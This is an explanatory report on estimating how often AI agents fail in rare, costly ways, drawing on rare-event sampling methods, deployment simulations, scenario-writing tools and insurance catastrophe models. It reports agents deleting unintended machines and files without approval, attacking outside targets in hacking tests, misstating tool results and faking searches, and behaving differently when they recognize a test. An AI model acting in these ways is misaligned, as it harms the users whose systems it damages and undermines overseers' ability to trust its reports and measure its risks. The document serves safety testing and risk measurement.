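The saving depends on the altered version failing in all the ways that the real one does. Suppose the altered version overwrites files in only one run out of 10,000. The testers would probably see no such run in their 1,000 and would estimate 0.0008, with no sign that anything was missing. If they did see one, its weight would be 0.0002 / 0.0001 = 2, and the estimate would rise to 0.0028.

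*Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions* (Angell, Singhal and colleagues, 2026) applied this method to five open models with 313 harmful requests. In an initial test with plain sampling, Llama-3.1-8B gave a harmful answer to 1.6% of the requests when asked once, but to 74% of them at least once in 10,000 attempts per request. It looked safer than Qwen2.5-7B in small samples but less safe in large ones.

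Angell and colleagues used altered versions of the models to estimate the probability of a harmful reply to each request with 10 to 20 times fewer samples. They could estimate probabilities of around one in 10,000 from 500 samples. The method also worked for flattery and invented facts in two of the models. Their estimates generally agreed with direct counts from 10,000 replies per request. This comparison is weakest for the rarest failures, because 10,000 replies would contain only about one harmful reply at a probability of one in 10,000, and the researchers left out requests for which the direct count was zero.

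*Rare Event Estimation via Iterative Unalignment* avoids this problem by choosing events whose true probability is easy to calculate. Most of the events were a particular word appearing somewhere in a text of 10 to 50 tokens (words or parts of words). At each step, a model assigns a probability to every possible next token, including those it doesn't generate. Adding up the target word's probabilities at each step until it first appears gives a precise answer even if the word almost never appears. The tests used two small models, GPT-2 Small and Gemma-2, and events as rare as one in a billion.

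For events rarer than one in ten million, the method used on average over 800 times less computing than plain sampling, even counting the computing needed to train the altered model. With 128 samples per estimate on GPT-2, 95% of the estimates for these events were within a factor of about 15 of the true value. For events that required three words together, the method used at most 35 times less computing, and for the most common of these it used more than plain sampling. A dangerous action by an agent usually requires several things to happen together, so it may be more like the three-word events.

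Reichherzer and colleagues tested a failure closer to practical use, insecure code written by Qwen3-8B when completing short pieces of code. Their method, ALE, measures the failure rate in an altered model that fails often, estimates how quickly the rate changes with the size of the alteration, and extrapolates back to the unaltered model. It needed about 1,000 labeled runs per case, plus a less demanding scan without labels, to estimate rates as low as about one in 100,000. Measuring such rates directly can take hundreds of thousands of runs.

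Reichherzer and colleagues compared 41 estimates with independent direct counts, and 37 were within a factor of three. Importance-sampling estimates from the same runs were about as accurate for failures that took a single form, but were sometimes far off for longer pieces of code that could fail in several ways. In one case, the altered model produced none of the failures that the real model did, and the importance-sampling estimate was about 1% of the direct count. In another case, the estimate was 11 times too high. The researchers could explain these errors only because they had the direct counts, which an auditor of a truly rare failure would not have.

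Long runs make reweighting harder because a run's weight is the product of the ratios at every step. Suppose the altered agent is 10% more likely than the real one to take each of 50 steps in one run, and 10% less likely to take each of 50 steps in another. Their weights differ by a factor of more than 20,000, so a few runs can dominate the estimate. Schwarzer and Niekum also warn that causing many severe failures on purpose may be dangerous even in a test. The Hugging Face breach, which began as a test of hacking abilities, shows that this is a practical problem.

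### Subset simulation

Structural engineers developed subset simulation to estimate very small failure probabilities. It treats a rare event as the last in a series of steps, each much more likely once the previous one has occurred. If one case in ten passes a first threshold, and one in ten of those passes a second, then one in 100 passes both. Testers can measure each step with a modest number of runs, although the final event may be far too rare to measure directly.

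*Quantifying Behavioral Tails in Black-Box Language Models* (Eshra, Al-Lawati and colleagues, 2026) builds on this idea with a method called RARETRAP. It measures how often a prompt makes a model repeat itself endlessly or produce an extremely long reply, which wastes computing time and money. The method starts with 1,000 random prompts and keeps the 100 with the longest replies. It then makes small random changes to those prompts, accepts a change only if the new reply is still above the length threshold, and continues until it has 900 new results. The rules for these changes preserve the original distribution's relative proportions among prompts that pass the threshold. The table shows the result for Claude Sonnet 4.6 at its high reasoning setting.

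| Stage | New prompts tested | Reply length reached (tokens) | Estimated share of all prompts |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1,000 | 878 | 1 in 10 |
| 2 | 900 | 1,719 | 1 in 100 |
| 3 | 900 | 8,118 | 1 in 1,000 |
| 4 | 900 | 20,000 | About 1 in 3,000 |

In the last stage, about a third of the prompts produced replies of at least 20,000 tokens, so the estimate is 0.1 × 0.1 × 0.1 × 0.335 = 0.000335. Plain sampling with the same 3,700 prompts would have produced about one such reply, too few for a useful estimate.

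RARETRAP needs only a model's replies, so outsiders can use it on commercial models that they can't alter or inspect. Eshra and colleagues used it to test ten open models as well as Claude Sonnet 4.6 and GPT-5.4. In four settings, they compared the average of five RARETRAP runs with plain sampling, and the average fell within the 95% range each time. They claim accuracy only for the range of probabilities in those four comparisons.

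The method needs a measure of severity that rises gradually, as reply length does, but many agent failures have no obvious intermediate stages. For example, an agent either deletes a database or doesn't. *Rare Event Estimation via Iterative Unalignment* tried a related method, which also makes small changes to sampled texts, on the appearance of particular words. That method found no examples of events rarer than about one in 100,000. Testers of a deletion scenario could perhaps use stages such as finding the database, gaining permission to change it and writing a delete command, but the estimate would exclude any failure that skipped a stage.

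### Which inputs count

Eshra and colleagues generated prompts by using a language model's vocabulary to turn random numbers into text. Their estimates changed when they changed the model that supplied the vocabulary. Nvidia's Nemotron Nano 9B gave an extremely long reply to 54.5% of prompts built from its own vocabulary and to 0.93% of prompts built from a small Qwen model's, a 59-fold difference. The same change raised OLMo-3-7B's rate from 0.39% to 1.6%. Both figures for each model are correct, because a failure probability is defined only for a stated mix of inputs, called its reference distribution. Eshra and colleagues therefore present their figures as a way to compare models under the same conditions, not as estimates of how often the behavior occurs in real use.

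Small differences in the wording of a request can change how likely a model is to give a harmful reply. Angell and colleagues had another AI model rewrite 309 of their harmful requests in 25 ways each, without trying to trick the model under test. They estimated that Llama-3.1-8B had about a one in eight million chance of replying harmfully to one request about spreading xenophobia, but a 28% chance with the rewrite most likely to draw a harmful reply.

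Even if only one user in 100,000 chose the risky wording and the rest used the original, the risky wording would account for almost all of the harmful replies. Measuring the original precisely would therefore be of little use without data on how people phrase the request.

Angell and colleagues also used 30% of the rewrites to predict the worst results among the other 70%, and the predictions were accurate. This was a fairly easy test, because nearly every request had rewrites in both groups. A harder test would hold out all the rewrites of some requests and predict the worst results among those.

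Developers can reduce the problem by testing with inputs that resemble real use. According to Eshra and colleagues, OpenAI does this with simulated conversations, but the method loses precision for sufficiently rare events. Combining realistic inputs with importance sampling or subset simulation would address both problems in principle. The result would still depend on the model behaving in the test as it does in use, which is doubtful for models that can recognize a test.

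### Tests with many steps

Most of these experiments measured single replies, short texts or answers to multiple-choice questions. The exceptions are Schwarzer and Niekum's grid, where a simulated agent took many steps, and *Tail-Influence Sampling for CVaR Policy Evaluation* (Bourigault, Ji and colleagues, 2026), which tested language models that review their own answers over several calls.

Complete runs are an inefficient way to study rare failures, because most of them never reach the steps where things go wrong. Bourigault and colleagues instead restart the process from chosen points, such as just after the model has given a wrong answer. They first run a small pilot to estimate how much the uncertainty at each point affects the worst results, then divide the remaining calls among the points in proportion to these estimates.

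In one set of tests by Bourigault and colleagues, a model answered a multiple-choice question and then reconsidered, challenged or checked its answer, for a total of two to ten calls. In another, it reviewed calculations based on company financial reports. The researchers fixed the probabilities of the models' replies in advance so that they could calculate the exact result and compare their estimates with it. They also tested simulated control tasks, including walking along a cliff edge and managing a warehouse's stock. In these, the method needed 2 to 4 times fewer steps than complete runs to reach the same accuracy.

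In tests on language models, the basic method sometimes did worse than dividing the calls evenly, because a small pilot can miss a rare but important outcome at some point in the run, and the method then gives that point too few calls. A safer version also takes into account how often a run reaches each point. In six-call financial reviews by the model Phi-4-mini, the safer version had 29% to 64% of the squared error of complete runs that used the same amount of compute. In three-call reviews by Qwen3-4B, complete runs still did better.

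These tests also measured the average score in the worst 10% of runs, not the probability of a failure. If a failure scores 0, a success scores 1, and 1% of runs fail, the worst 10% contain one failure for every nine successes and average 0.9. The average then depends only on the overall failure rate, so focusing on the tail has no advantage. Bourigault and colleagues prove this for any case in which the share of runs with imperfect results is smaller than the share being averaged.

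The review process was also much simpler than an agent's work. Each call depended only on the latest answer and the model's stated confidence in it, so there were at most 91 distinct situations. An agent's next action can depend on every file it has changed and every message it has read. To restart an agent just before a possible failure, testers would have to save its entire working environment and memory. They could do this in a test network, but they could not cover every situation in advance and would have to choose which ones to save.

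## Building a scenario set for one AI agent

To build an event set for an agent, testers need situations to test and an estimate of how often each arises in real use. OpenAI, Anthropic and the driverless-car company Waymo have developed ways to generate test situations, but not all of their methods provide frequencies.

### Replaying real conversations

OpenAI draws scenarios from its own logs with a method called Deployment Simulation. In *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment*, Williams, Sheahan and colleagues (2026) took conversations between users and an older model, removed identifying details and cut each conversation off after a user message. A new model then wrote the next reply, and an AI grader checked it for 20 kinds of misbehavior. Because the conversations are a random sample of ordinary ChatGPT use (without business customers or file attachments), the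 share of replies showing each kind of misbehavior is a direct forecast of how often it will occur after release.

The team used about 1.3 million conversations with four models in the GPT-5 series. They finalized their predictions for GPT-5.4 after its release but before looking at the results. The table gives some of the best and worst predictions, as rates per 100,000 replies.

| Misbehavior | Previous model, actual | GPT-5.4, predicted | GPT-5.4, actual |
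|---|---|---|---|
| Misstating or inventing a tool's results | 65.0 | 198.2 | 206.8 |
| Helping with violent wrongdoing | 25.0 | 15.9 | 15.9 |
| Hateful content | 17.9 | 25.1 | 39.0 |
| Harassment | 56.0 | 36.5 | 63.4 |
| Stating facts that its own reasoning treats as untrue | 267.7 | 127.2 | 322.3 |
| Using a web browser as a calculator while appearing to search | 11.0 | 1.7 | 35.2 |

OpenAI's *Predicting model behavior before release by simulating deployment* (2026) reports that the typical prediction across all the models was off by a factor of 1.5. The worst prediction for GPT-5.4, in the last row, was 21 times too low. To find out why, Williams and his co-authors had GPT-5.4 replay its own conversations. A perfect simulation would have reproduced the model's actual rates, but this one did not, so the software around the model must have differed from the software used in deployment. They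 estimate that without this difference, the largest error would have been about 2.5-fold.

They also compared the method with OpenAI's usual test, which uses conversations where earlier models misbehaved. They looked at 13 cases in which the rate of some kind of banned content had changed by a factor of at least 1.5 from one model to the next. The simulation predicted the direction of the change in 12 cases and the usual test in 7. In three of the usual test's six misses, it found no failures in either model.

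Assuming that each rate would stay the same was a harder baseline to beat. For GPT-5.4, the simulation was more accurate than this baseline in 11 of 20 categories but no better on average. It did better in 8 of the 11 categories whose rates changed by a factor of 1.5 or more, but in only 3 of the other 9. A developer can't know before release which rates will change that much.

Deployment Simulation can estimate how often failures occur, but only for fairly common ones. OpenAI puts the limit at about one in 200,000 messages. A failure that occurs once in ten million conversations has only about a 10% chance of appearing in a sample of a million conversations.

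Agents are harder to replay than chatbots because an agent may use tools hundreds of times in one session and change files as it goes. Letting an unreleased agent act on live systems could cause the harm the test is meant to predict. Williams and colleagues instead had a second AI model imitate the tools' responses in coding sessions by OpenAI employees. They gave this model the original session, a copy of the code from that time, a database of past tool responses and read-only access to network services. Another model tried to pick the real session from a pair of one real and one simulated session. It chose the simulated one 49.5% of the time, close to the 50% expected from guessing, compared with 11.6% when the imitating model had none of these aids.

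OpenAI now reports such simulations in its system cards, the safety reports it publishes with new models. The simulation in the *GPT-5.6 System Card* (2026) predicted that GPT-5.6 Sol would take severe unwanted actions more often than GPT-5.5 in OpenAI's internal coding work. Monitoring of that work showed an increase of similar size.

OpenAI replayed 54,218 internal coding tasks with two models for its *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026). Its monitor flagged 34 severe actions by Astra and 73 by GPT-5.6 Sol. At Astra's rate, a million tasks would include about 630 severe actions. But OpenAI warns that its employees' work differs from its customers'. The severe category also covers any action that a reasonable user would probably not expect and would strongly object to, from disabling a monitoring system to deleting cloud data without approval. The count therefore does not show how many of the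 630 would cost a company millions of dollars.

Researchers without access to private logs can replay public conversations. Williams and his co-authors tried this with 100,000 conversations from WildChat, a public collection from 2023 and 2024. The predictions were off by a factor of 2.44 on average, compared with 1.75 for recent private data. OpenAI found that predictions from WildChat were least accurate where use had changed most since then, especially for technical and agentic misbehavior. A company that wants rates for a coding agent will therefore probably need its own logs.

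### Scenarios written by AI

Bloom, an open-source tool from Anthropic, writes new scenarios for a behavior that the researcher chooses. Gupta, Fronsdal and colleagues (2025), in *Bloom*, describe four stages:

1. An AI model reads a description of the behavior, such as resisting shutdown, along with any examples.
2. It writes scenarios meant to bring the behavior out, each with a situation, a user and a set of tools.
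3. It runs each scenario with the model under test, playing the part of the user and the tools, until the behavior appears or the conversation reaches a set length.
4. A judge model scores each conversation from 1 to 10 for how strongly the behavior appeared.

The main result is the elicitation rate, the share of conversations that score 7 or more. To check it, the researchers instructed models to show ten odd behaviors, such as flattery, and compared them with the same models without the instructions. Bloom separated the two versions for every behavior except self-promotion, which the uninstructed models showed about as often. The best judge model's scores agreed well with human scores on 40 conversations (rank correlation 0.86).

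But the elicitation rate, like a red team's success rate, doesn't measure how often the behavior would occur in real use. It also depends on which model runs the scenarios. For one behavior, growing increasingly cheerful during a conversation, the gap between the two versions was about 6 points when Claude Opus 4.1 ran the scenarios and about 1 point when GPT-5 did.

Bloom can supply examples, and comparisons between models tested in the same way. For instance, it could write hundreds of versions of a confusing request to a coding agent. Testers would still have to count how many were really different, since one of Bloom's settings produces 50 scenarios by making small changes to ten. Gupta and colleagues also warn that simulated tools can't show behavior that depends on real consequences, such as changes to actual files.

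### Reconstructed car crashes

Waymo has built scenarios from fatal crashes between human drivers. In *Waymo simulated driving behavior in reconstructed fatal crashes*, Scanlon, Kusano and colleagues simulated how the company's software would have driven in their place. The crashes took place in Chandler, Arizona, between 2008 and 2017, according to 9to5Google. The software avoided the crash in all 52 simulations where it replaced the driver who had started it. When it replaced the other driver, it avoided 82% of the crashes by driving smoothly, without hard braking.

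A later study, *Collision Avoidance Effectiveness of an Automated Driving System* (Scanlon, Kusano and colleagues, 2026), compares Waymo's software with a simulated driver who, unlike any real person, is always attentive. In 16 conflicts, the software reduced the risk of serious injury by 93% and the attentive driver reduced it by 84%. The software did better in every simulated event, but 16 is a small sample. Testers of a coding agent could make a similar comparison by giving careful engineers the same tasks.

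We know how frequent the Chandler crashes were because the researchers started from a census of fatal crashes in a known place and period. Reports of agent failures are far from a census. Even a complete census would contain only crashes that people failed to avoid, so the reconstructions would not reveal whether the software mishandles situations that people find easy.

Waymo also tests its software on a wider set of urgent conflicts that other road users start. *Collision Avoidance Testing*, by Kusano, Beatty and colleagues, acknowledges that the number of possible dangerous scenarios may be infinite. Waymo (2022) compares the results with those of the attentive driver and of earlier software versions. Comparing versions can show that a new one handles a conflict worse. To predict crashes per year, Waymo would also need to know how often each conflict arises.

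### Fitting the parts of a catastrophe model to an agent

The following example is illustrative, and its numbers are invented. A company gives a coding agent access to its databases and runs 1,000,000 sessions a year. Its managers worry that the agent will permanently delete a production database, meaning one that customers rely on. They identify three triggers:

- The user's instruction is ambiguous (2% of sessions).
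- The agent is working with a production system that it could mistake for a test copy (1%).
- The system has no working backup (5%).

OpenAI found a real case with similar features while monitoring GPT-5.6 Sol. A user told the agent to delete three remote virtual machines, which are computers simulated in software. The agent could not find machines with those names where it looked, so it chose three others without asking, stopped the programs running on them and deleted working files. It later acknowledged that unsaved work on one of the machines might be lost.

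| Part of the model | For a storm | For the coding agent |
|---|---|---|
| Hazard | Wind speed at each address | A session with an ambiguous instruction and a production system that looks like a test copy |
| Exposure | Insured buildings, with their construction and value | Databases the agent can reach, with their contents and backups |
| Vulnerability | Damage to a building at each wind speed | How often the agent deletes the database in such a session, and what the deletion costs |
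| Financial terms | Deductibles and policy limits | Contracts and insurance that determine who pays |

Ambiguity varies in degree, as wind speed does. The GPT-6 Astra card reports a test in which the UK AI Security Institute gave Astra difficult hacking exercises in a simulated network. Astra attacked outside targets in 60 of 499 runs when the instructions did not mention whether the internet was off limits, and in 2 of 500 when they ruled out internet access more explicitly. Testers could measure the deletion rate at several levels of ambiguity and draw a curve like the ones that relate wind speed to damage.

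The match is weakest for vulnerability. A house's resistance to wind changes slowly, while a software update can change the agent's deletion rate overnight. Trout and colleagues suggest that insurers use test scores in place of claims data when they set prices. In this example, a score would supply the deletion rate but not how often the triggers occur.

### The event set

If the triggers are independent, all three occur together in 1,000,000 × 0.02 × 0.01 × 0.05 = 10 sessions a year. The testers build a safe copy of the company's network and stage 1,000 sessions with all three triggers, as many as the company would see in a century. The agent deletes the database in 30 of them, or 3%. The company should expect 10 × 0.03 = 0.3 permanent deletions a year, or one every 3.3 years. At $2 million each, the average annual loss is $0.6 million.

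Replaying logs would be a poor way to find this failure. A permanent deletion has a probability of 3 in 10 million per session, so even the whole year's sessions would have only a 26% chance of including one.

A fuller event set also needs rows for other combinations of triggers. Suppose the testers stage 1,000 runs of each combination below.

| Ambiguous instruction | Looks like a test copy | Working backup | Sessions a year | Deletions in 1,000 runs | Expected deletions a year |
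|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Yes | Yes | No | 10 | 30 | 0.3 |
| Yes | Yes | Yes | 190 | 30 | 5.7 |
| No | Yes | No | 490 | 0 | Between 0 and 1.5 |
| Yes | No | No | 990 | 0 | Between 0 and 3 |

The second row has the same deletion rate as the first because this agent does not check for backups before it acts. The company can restore the data in these cases, so they add only $57,000 a year to the average loss, assuming each deletion costs $10,000.

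The last two rows are more worrying than they look, because 1,000 runs without a failure can't rule out a failure rate of 0.3%. These combinations are much more common than the first, so that rate would mean about 1.5 permanent deletions a year in one row and 3 in the other. The testers would need about 10,000 runs without a deletion to show that the last row contributes less than the first, though a method such as importance sampling could reduce that number.

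### Changing the assumptions

The next table returns to the first row, in which all three triggers occur together.

| Assumption | Sessions a year | Deletion rate | Deletions a year | Average annual loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original estimate | 10 | 3% | 0.3 | $0.6 million |
| Deletion rate at the low end of its range | 10 | 2.1% | 0.21 | $0.42 million |
| Deletion rate at the high end of its range | 10 | 4.3% | 0.43 | $0.86 million |
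| Half of the confusable systems lack backups | 100 | 3% | 3 | $6 million |
| Half lack backups, and an update raises the deletion rate tenfold | 100 | 30% | 30 | $60 million |

With 30 deletions in 1,000 runs, the 95% range for the true rate is about 2.1% to 4.3%, and the loss varies by a factor of about two across that range. If the confusable systems are also the ones that lack backups, the loss changes by a factor of ten. This overlap is quite likely, because a team that doesn't label its systems clearly may also neglect its backups.

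Counting each trigger separately would not reveal the problem, because half of the confusable systems could lack backups while the share of all sessions without a backup stayed at 5%. The three separate percentages are consistent with anywhere from 0 to 10,000 sessions a year having all three triggers (10,000 is every session with a confusable system). At a 3% deletion rate, that is between 0 and 300 permanent deletions a year.

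A fairly small sample of logs would narrow this range, but more staged runs would not. Among 10,000 sessions, about 100 would involve a confusable system. About 5 of those would lack a backup if backups were independent of labeling, compared with about 50 if half of the confusable systems lacked backups. The company could also check the backup of every system with a confusing name and fix any backups that don't work.

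A tenfold change after an update is large but plausible. The GPT-6 Astra card includes tests in realistic workplace software, with ambiguous instructions and similar-looking resources. Without special instructions about when to ask for approval, GPT-5.6 Sol took a destructive action in 2.9% of cases, and the newer Astra did so in 0.0%. In ordinary ChatGPT use, by contrast, the rate of extremist content rose about 18-fold from GPT-5 to GPT-5.1, although the rate was so low that it was based on very few cases.

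The workplace tests also show how much a safeguard can help. When OpenAI gave the models a policy on when to ask the user for approval, the rate of destructive actions by GPT-5.6 Sol and its two smaller versions fell to 0.0%, from a range of 2.4% to 2.9%. A company that used such a policy would have to repeat its staged runs, because the old 3% rate would no longer apply.

Thirty deletions a year would mean one every 12 days. A real company would probably turn the agent off after the first or second, so $60 million is more useful as a measure of how dangerous the agent has become than as a forecast of the year's loss. The figure also covers only one company, and the same update could affect many others at once.

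### Steps for a tester

The same approach can be used for other agents and other kinds of harm:

1. **List the triggers.** Start with past incidents, near misses and experts' scenarios. Define each trigger so that two people reading the same session would usually agree on whether it is present. "Ambiguous instruction" is too vague, but "the instruction names a system that doesn't exist" is easy to check.

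2. **Measure their frequencies in logs.** Count combinations of triggers as well as each one alone. An AI grader can label thousands of sessions, but people should check a sample, because small error rates matter for rare triggers. If a trigger is present in 1% of sessions and the grader wrongly reports it in 1% of the rest, the measured frequency will be almost twice the true one.

3. **Sample combinations.** Draw whole sessions from the logs where possible, so that triggers that tend to occur together stay together. If a combination is too rare to appear, estimate its frequency from the pairs that do appear, and record that it is an estimate.

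4. **Stage the rare ones.** Use a copy of the network in which the agent can really delete things. The digital bank Nubank tests its customer-service agents with simulated responses from any tool that could change data. This is quick, with 100 conversations in under ten minutes, but *Screen Before You Serve* (2026) acknowledges that it leaves lasting changes and side effects untested. The copy also has to look real to the agent. In OpenAI's replay of coding tasks, Astra's reasoning showed awareness of being tested in 9.6% of sessions, compared with 0.76% in the original sessions, which came from several models.

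5. **Score severity.** Record what happened, such as the number of records lost and hours of downtime, and then convert it to dollars. OpenAI's monitor grades actions from 0 to 4, which is useful for sorting them, but a grade of 3 can't be multiplied by a yearly rate to give an expected loss.

6. **Reweight the results.** Each staged run should count for the number of real sessions it represents. In the example, 10 sessions a year divided by 1,000 runs gives a weight of 0.01 for each run in the first row, and the weight in the second row is 0.19. The four rows together had 60 deletions in 4,000 runs, or 1.5%. Without weights, a tester might apply that rate to all million sessions and predict 15,000 deletions a year instead of about 6.

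7. **Hold some incidents back for checking.** Set them aside before listing the triggers, and preferably choose the most recent ones. If 3 of 10 held-back incidents don't fit any row of the event set, the list of triggers is missing something important. Then compare the predicted rates with later use. The example's first two rows predict about three deletions in six months, nearly all of them recoverable. If there are none, which would have only a 5% chance if the prediction were right, the triggers are probably rarer than the logs suggested or the agent behaves differently in staged runs.

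## Where the transfer to AI agents breaks down

A scenario set for an AI agent starts to go out of date when the developer replaces the agent's model. Storms also change as the oceans warm, but slowly enough that modelers can still learn from hurricanes of a century ago. Unlike storms, agents can also recognize that they are being tested, share a software fault with thousands of other agents, or cause kinds of damage that nobody knows how to measure.

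### Models that change within months

METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems, measures progress by the length of the tasks that agents can complete. Its 50% time horizon is the task length, in hours of work for a human expert, at which it expects an agent to succeed half the time. *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)* (Cotra, 2026) reports that the horizon doubled a little less than twice a year from 2019 to 2025. *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work* (Faisal, 2026), a news report on METR's update of November 20, 2026, puts the current doubling time at about 3.6 months, or tenfold growth a year. Metavert's *METR Benchmarking* gives an October doubling time of 129 days, with a 95% range of 104 to 158 days, which implies 5-fold to 11-fold growth a year.

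Forecasters have struggled to predict how fast AI agents improve. In January 2026 Cotra, who now works at METR, expected the longest horizon to reach about 24 hours by the end of the year and gave only a 20% chance that it would exceed 40 hours. The best model measured at the time had a horizon of about 5 hours, and its successor, released two and a half months after it, had a horizon of about 12. By November, according to Faisal, OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra could finish tasks that take a person about a working week.

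The growth rate of AI time horizons is better established than their length. The 95% range for Cotra's 12-hour figure runs from 5.3 to 66 hours, because METR had few tasks that long. METR's November update, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026), adds that capabilities relevant to AI R&D are getting harder to measure. In *Robustness check of METR’s time horizon trend*, ErnestScribbler (2026) reanalyzed the data to allow for uncertainty in how long people take to complete the tasks. The doubling time changed by less than 10% in every version, but a systematic error in the human times could shift the horizons themselves by a factor of 2.3 in either direction. Work inside companies also looks different from METR's tidy tasks. In *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, Naam (2026) calculates that extrapolations from METR's results,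 at an 80% success rate, give task lengths 33 times those in OpenAI's internal data and 41 times those in Google's.

A time horizon, even if measured perfectly, is not a failure rate. METR doesn't report the task length at which agents succeed 99% of the time, because that would take many more tasks and a few broken ones could distort the result. The trend in time horizons still matters to testers because companies give longer tasks and wider access to agents that can handle them. This new work adds situations missing from the old event set and increases the exposure.

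Replacing an agent's model affects the vulnerability module most directly, because a new model can fail much more or much less often than the old one, as OpenAI's tests showed. A company can't wait for its own records to show whether failures have become more or less frequent. Suppose its agent causes a serious failure 0.3 times a year on average, and the developer replaces the model every four months. Each model then has a 90% chance of causing no such failure before it is replaced. Insurance claims are slower still, since Trout and colleagues estimate that useful claims data can take a year or more to reach the people who set prices.

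Testers can reduce how much they must redo when the AI model changes by keeping the parts of the catastrophe model separate, as hurricane modelers do. The share of systems without a backup doesn't depend on which AI model a company uses, so a new AI model requires new staged runs but not a completely new event set. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* reports that an evaluation takes about 1,000 runs, which should take a day but usually take at least one to two weeks because the software breaks and people have to check for cheating. In May 2026 the page listed three recent models that METR had not yet measured. Retesting at every change is therefore practical for one company's most dangerous scenarios, but probably not for thousands of scenarios.

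Exposure also needs updating. Trout and colleagues suggest that premiums should follow how much a customer uses AI, not just its revenue or number of employees, because usage tends to jump when a company moves from a trial to regular operation.

### Models that recognize a test

A language model reads the whole test scenario, and its reasoning sometimes includes a remark that the situation looks like a test. If the agent is more careful as a result, staged runs will make it look safer than it is. This also biases the vulnerability module, and more runs don't help because they all have the same bias.

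In OpenAI's replay of coding tasks, Astra's reasoning showed awareness of a test in 9.6% of sessions. If Astra made no mistakes in those sessions and behaved normally in the rest, its true failure rate would be roughly 1 / (1 − 0.096) = 1.11 times the measured rate. This error is small compared with the others in a scenario set.

The error could be much larger in scenarios that testers write themselves, since they deliberately combine several unusual conditions. If an agent recognized 90% of these sessions as tests and never deleted anything in them, a measured deletion rate of 3% would mean a true rate of 30%. The bias could also go the other way, because an agent that believes nothing is real may be less careful. These percentages count only the sessions where the model's reasoning mentions a test, so the true share of sessions it recognizes as tests could be higher.

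More realistic tests help, but it is unclear how much. Another model could not tell OpenAI's most realistic simulated sessions from real ones, yet Astra still showed awareness of being tested in some later replays. Comparing two finished sessions is a different task from working inside one, so a simulation that passes the comparison may still be recognized as a test by the model working inside it.

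Testers can also read the model's reasoning. METR's *Progress Report June-August 2025* (2025) describes how an AI review of GPT-5's reasoning helped METR conclude that the model was probably not underperforming on purpose. The same review found many cases of cheating. METR also asked OpenAI to complete a checklist about the model, and the answers made METR more confident that its results were not misleading. METR was checking for hidden ability, but testers could look for hidden misbehavior in the same records. They could also compare the failure rate in runs where the reasoning mentions a test with the rate in runs where it doesn't. A large gap would be a warning, but a small one would be only mildly reassuring, because a model may recognize a test without mentioning it in its reasoning.

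The best available check is to compare the predicted failure rate with the rate observed in monitoring after release, as OpenAI has done for its own coding agents. This works only for failures common enough to show up in monitoring.

### Attackers and users who adapt

Attackers change the yearly rates in the event set, and new AI models can change them abruptly. In November 2025 Anthropic reportedly caught state-backed attackers who had used its Claude model for 80% to 90% of the tactical work in a spying campaign. In April 2026 it announced Claude Mythos Preview, which could find and exploit unknown flaws in every major operating system and web browser. Anthropic first restricted access so that defenders could repair their software. Mozilla, the maker of Firefox, used the model and released 423 security fixes that April, compared with 258 in all of 2025. Trout and colleagues, who report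 these cases, point out that a new model can change the risk for everyone even if the model itself has no flaw.

An attack rate estimated from 2025 data would have been wrong by the following spring. Attackers and defenders had both improved, so it would have been hard to tell whether the estimate was too high or too low. A company can update part of the estimate itself by counting the hidden instructions that reach its agent each week, but those counts won't include attacks that use a method its filters fail to detect.

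Users also adapt. In early 2023, some people prompted Microsoft's Bing Chat to act as an evil character and posted the results online. The chatbot's searches then found those posts, which made it easier to bring the character out again. Publishing these failures made them more likely to recur, whereas cataloging hurricanes has no effect on future hurricanes. Adaptation can also reduce risk. Trout and colleagues think that incidents per unit of use have fallen partly because people have learned where AI works reliably. Because users adapt in both ways, a tester who uses last year's logs as the reference distribution is measuring how people used AI last year.

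### Failures that copies share

A catastrophe model's final step adds up losses across a portfolio. One hurricane can damage many houses, but only in one region, so an insurer can spread its risk by covering houses in both Florida and Japan. Copies of an AI model have the same faults wherever they run, so covering users in different places doesn't spread the risk in the same way. Trout and colleagues cite one estimate that three developers supply over 80% of deployments, and another that three cloud companies supply about 60% of the computing, storage and networking that agents rely on.

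Suppose an insurer covers 10,000 companies, and each has a 1% chance a year of losing $1 million to an agent failure. In the first row below, all failures are independent. In the other two rows, each company has a 0.9% chance a year of an independent failure, and each AI model has a 0.1% chance a year of a fault that affects every company using it. Amounts are in millions of dollars.

| Models in use | Average yearly loss | Standard deviation | Yearly chance of a shared fault | Loss from a shared fault |
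|---|---|---|---|---|
| Any number, with no shared faults | 100 | 10 | None | None |
| One | 100 | 313 | 0.1% | 10,000 |
| Three, with equal shares | 100 | 181 | 0.3% | 3,333 |

The average is the same in each row, so a premium based on the average would not reflect the difference between rows. Ten years of claims would not reflect it either, because in the second row they would have about a 99% chance of containing no shared fault. Using three models instead of one makes the largest loss smaller but more frequent.

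Insurers normally reduce uncertainty by adding customers. When losses are independent, the standard deviation as a share of the average falls with the square root of the number of customers (Gomes, 2026, *Your SaaS Is an Insurance Product*). With 100,000 companies, that share would fall from 10% to about 3% in the first row but stay at about 300% in the second.

Developers have already released changes that affected many customers at once. In 2025 OpenAI updated its GPT-4o model to be more agreeable, then withdrew the update a week later because the model was flattering users and reinforcing some people's delusions. Researchers also found a flaw that could have leaked customer data from every agent built with Salesforce's Agentforce product. A shared cause can also be legal, such as a court ruling that makes thousands of companies liable for something their insurers had considered safe.

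Leung, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *The Insurability Frontier of AI Risk*, compared 55 kinds of AI threat with 26 insurance products and exclusions. They concluded that reliance on a few underlying models is the clearest new problem for insurers, while problems such as false output or gradual loss of accuracy are more familiar. They quote Kevin Kalinich of the insurance broker Aon, who warned that an AI provider's mistake could create "a systemic, correlated, aggregated risk", which he thinks would be harder for insurers to absorb than a very large loss at one company.

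The 80% figure probably overstates the danger. Trout and colleagues note that each provider offers several families of models, which fail in different ways, and that most application developers keep a backup from another provider. Developers also repair flaws quickly and rebuild much of their software every few months, so a hidden fault has less time to cause harm than asbestos had. So far, researchers have found most of the documented flaws before anyone exploited them on a large scale.

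This argument is convincing for outages. If a model stops responding, a company notices at once and can switch. A backup helps much less when the model keeps running but acts wrongly, because the company has to notice the problem before it can switch. Trout and colleagues say that agents often look healthy while producing plausible but wrong results. Switching also can't undo a payment or a deletion. Fast repair carries a risk too, because a system that delivers a fix to every customer within hours can deliver a new fault just as fast, as happened with CrowdStrike's update.

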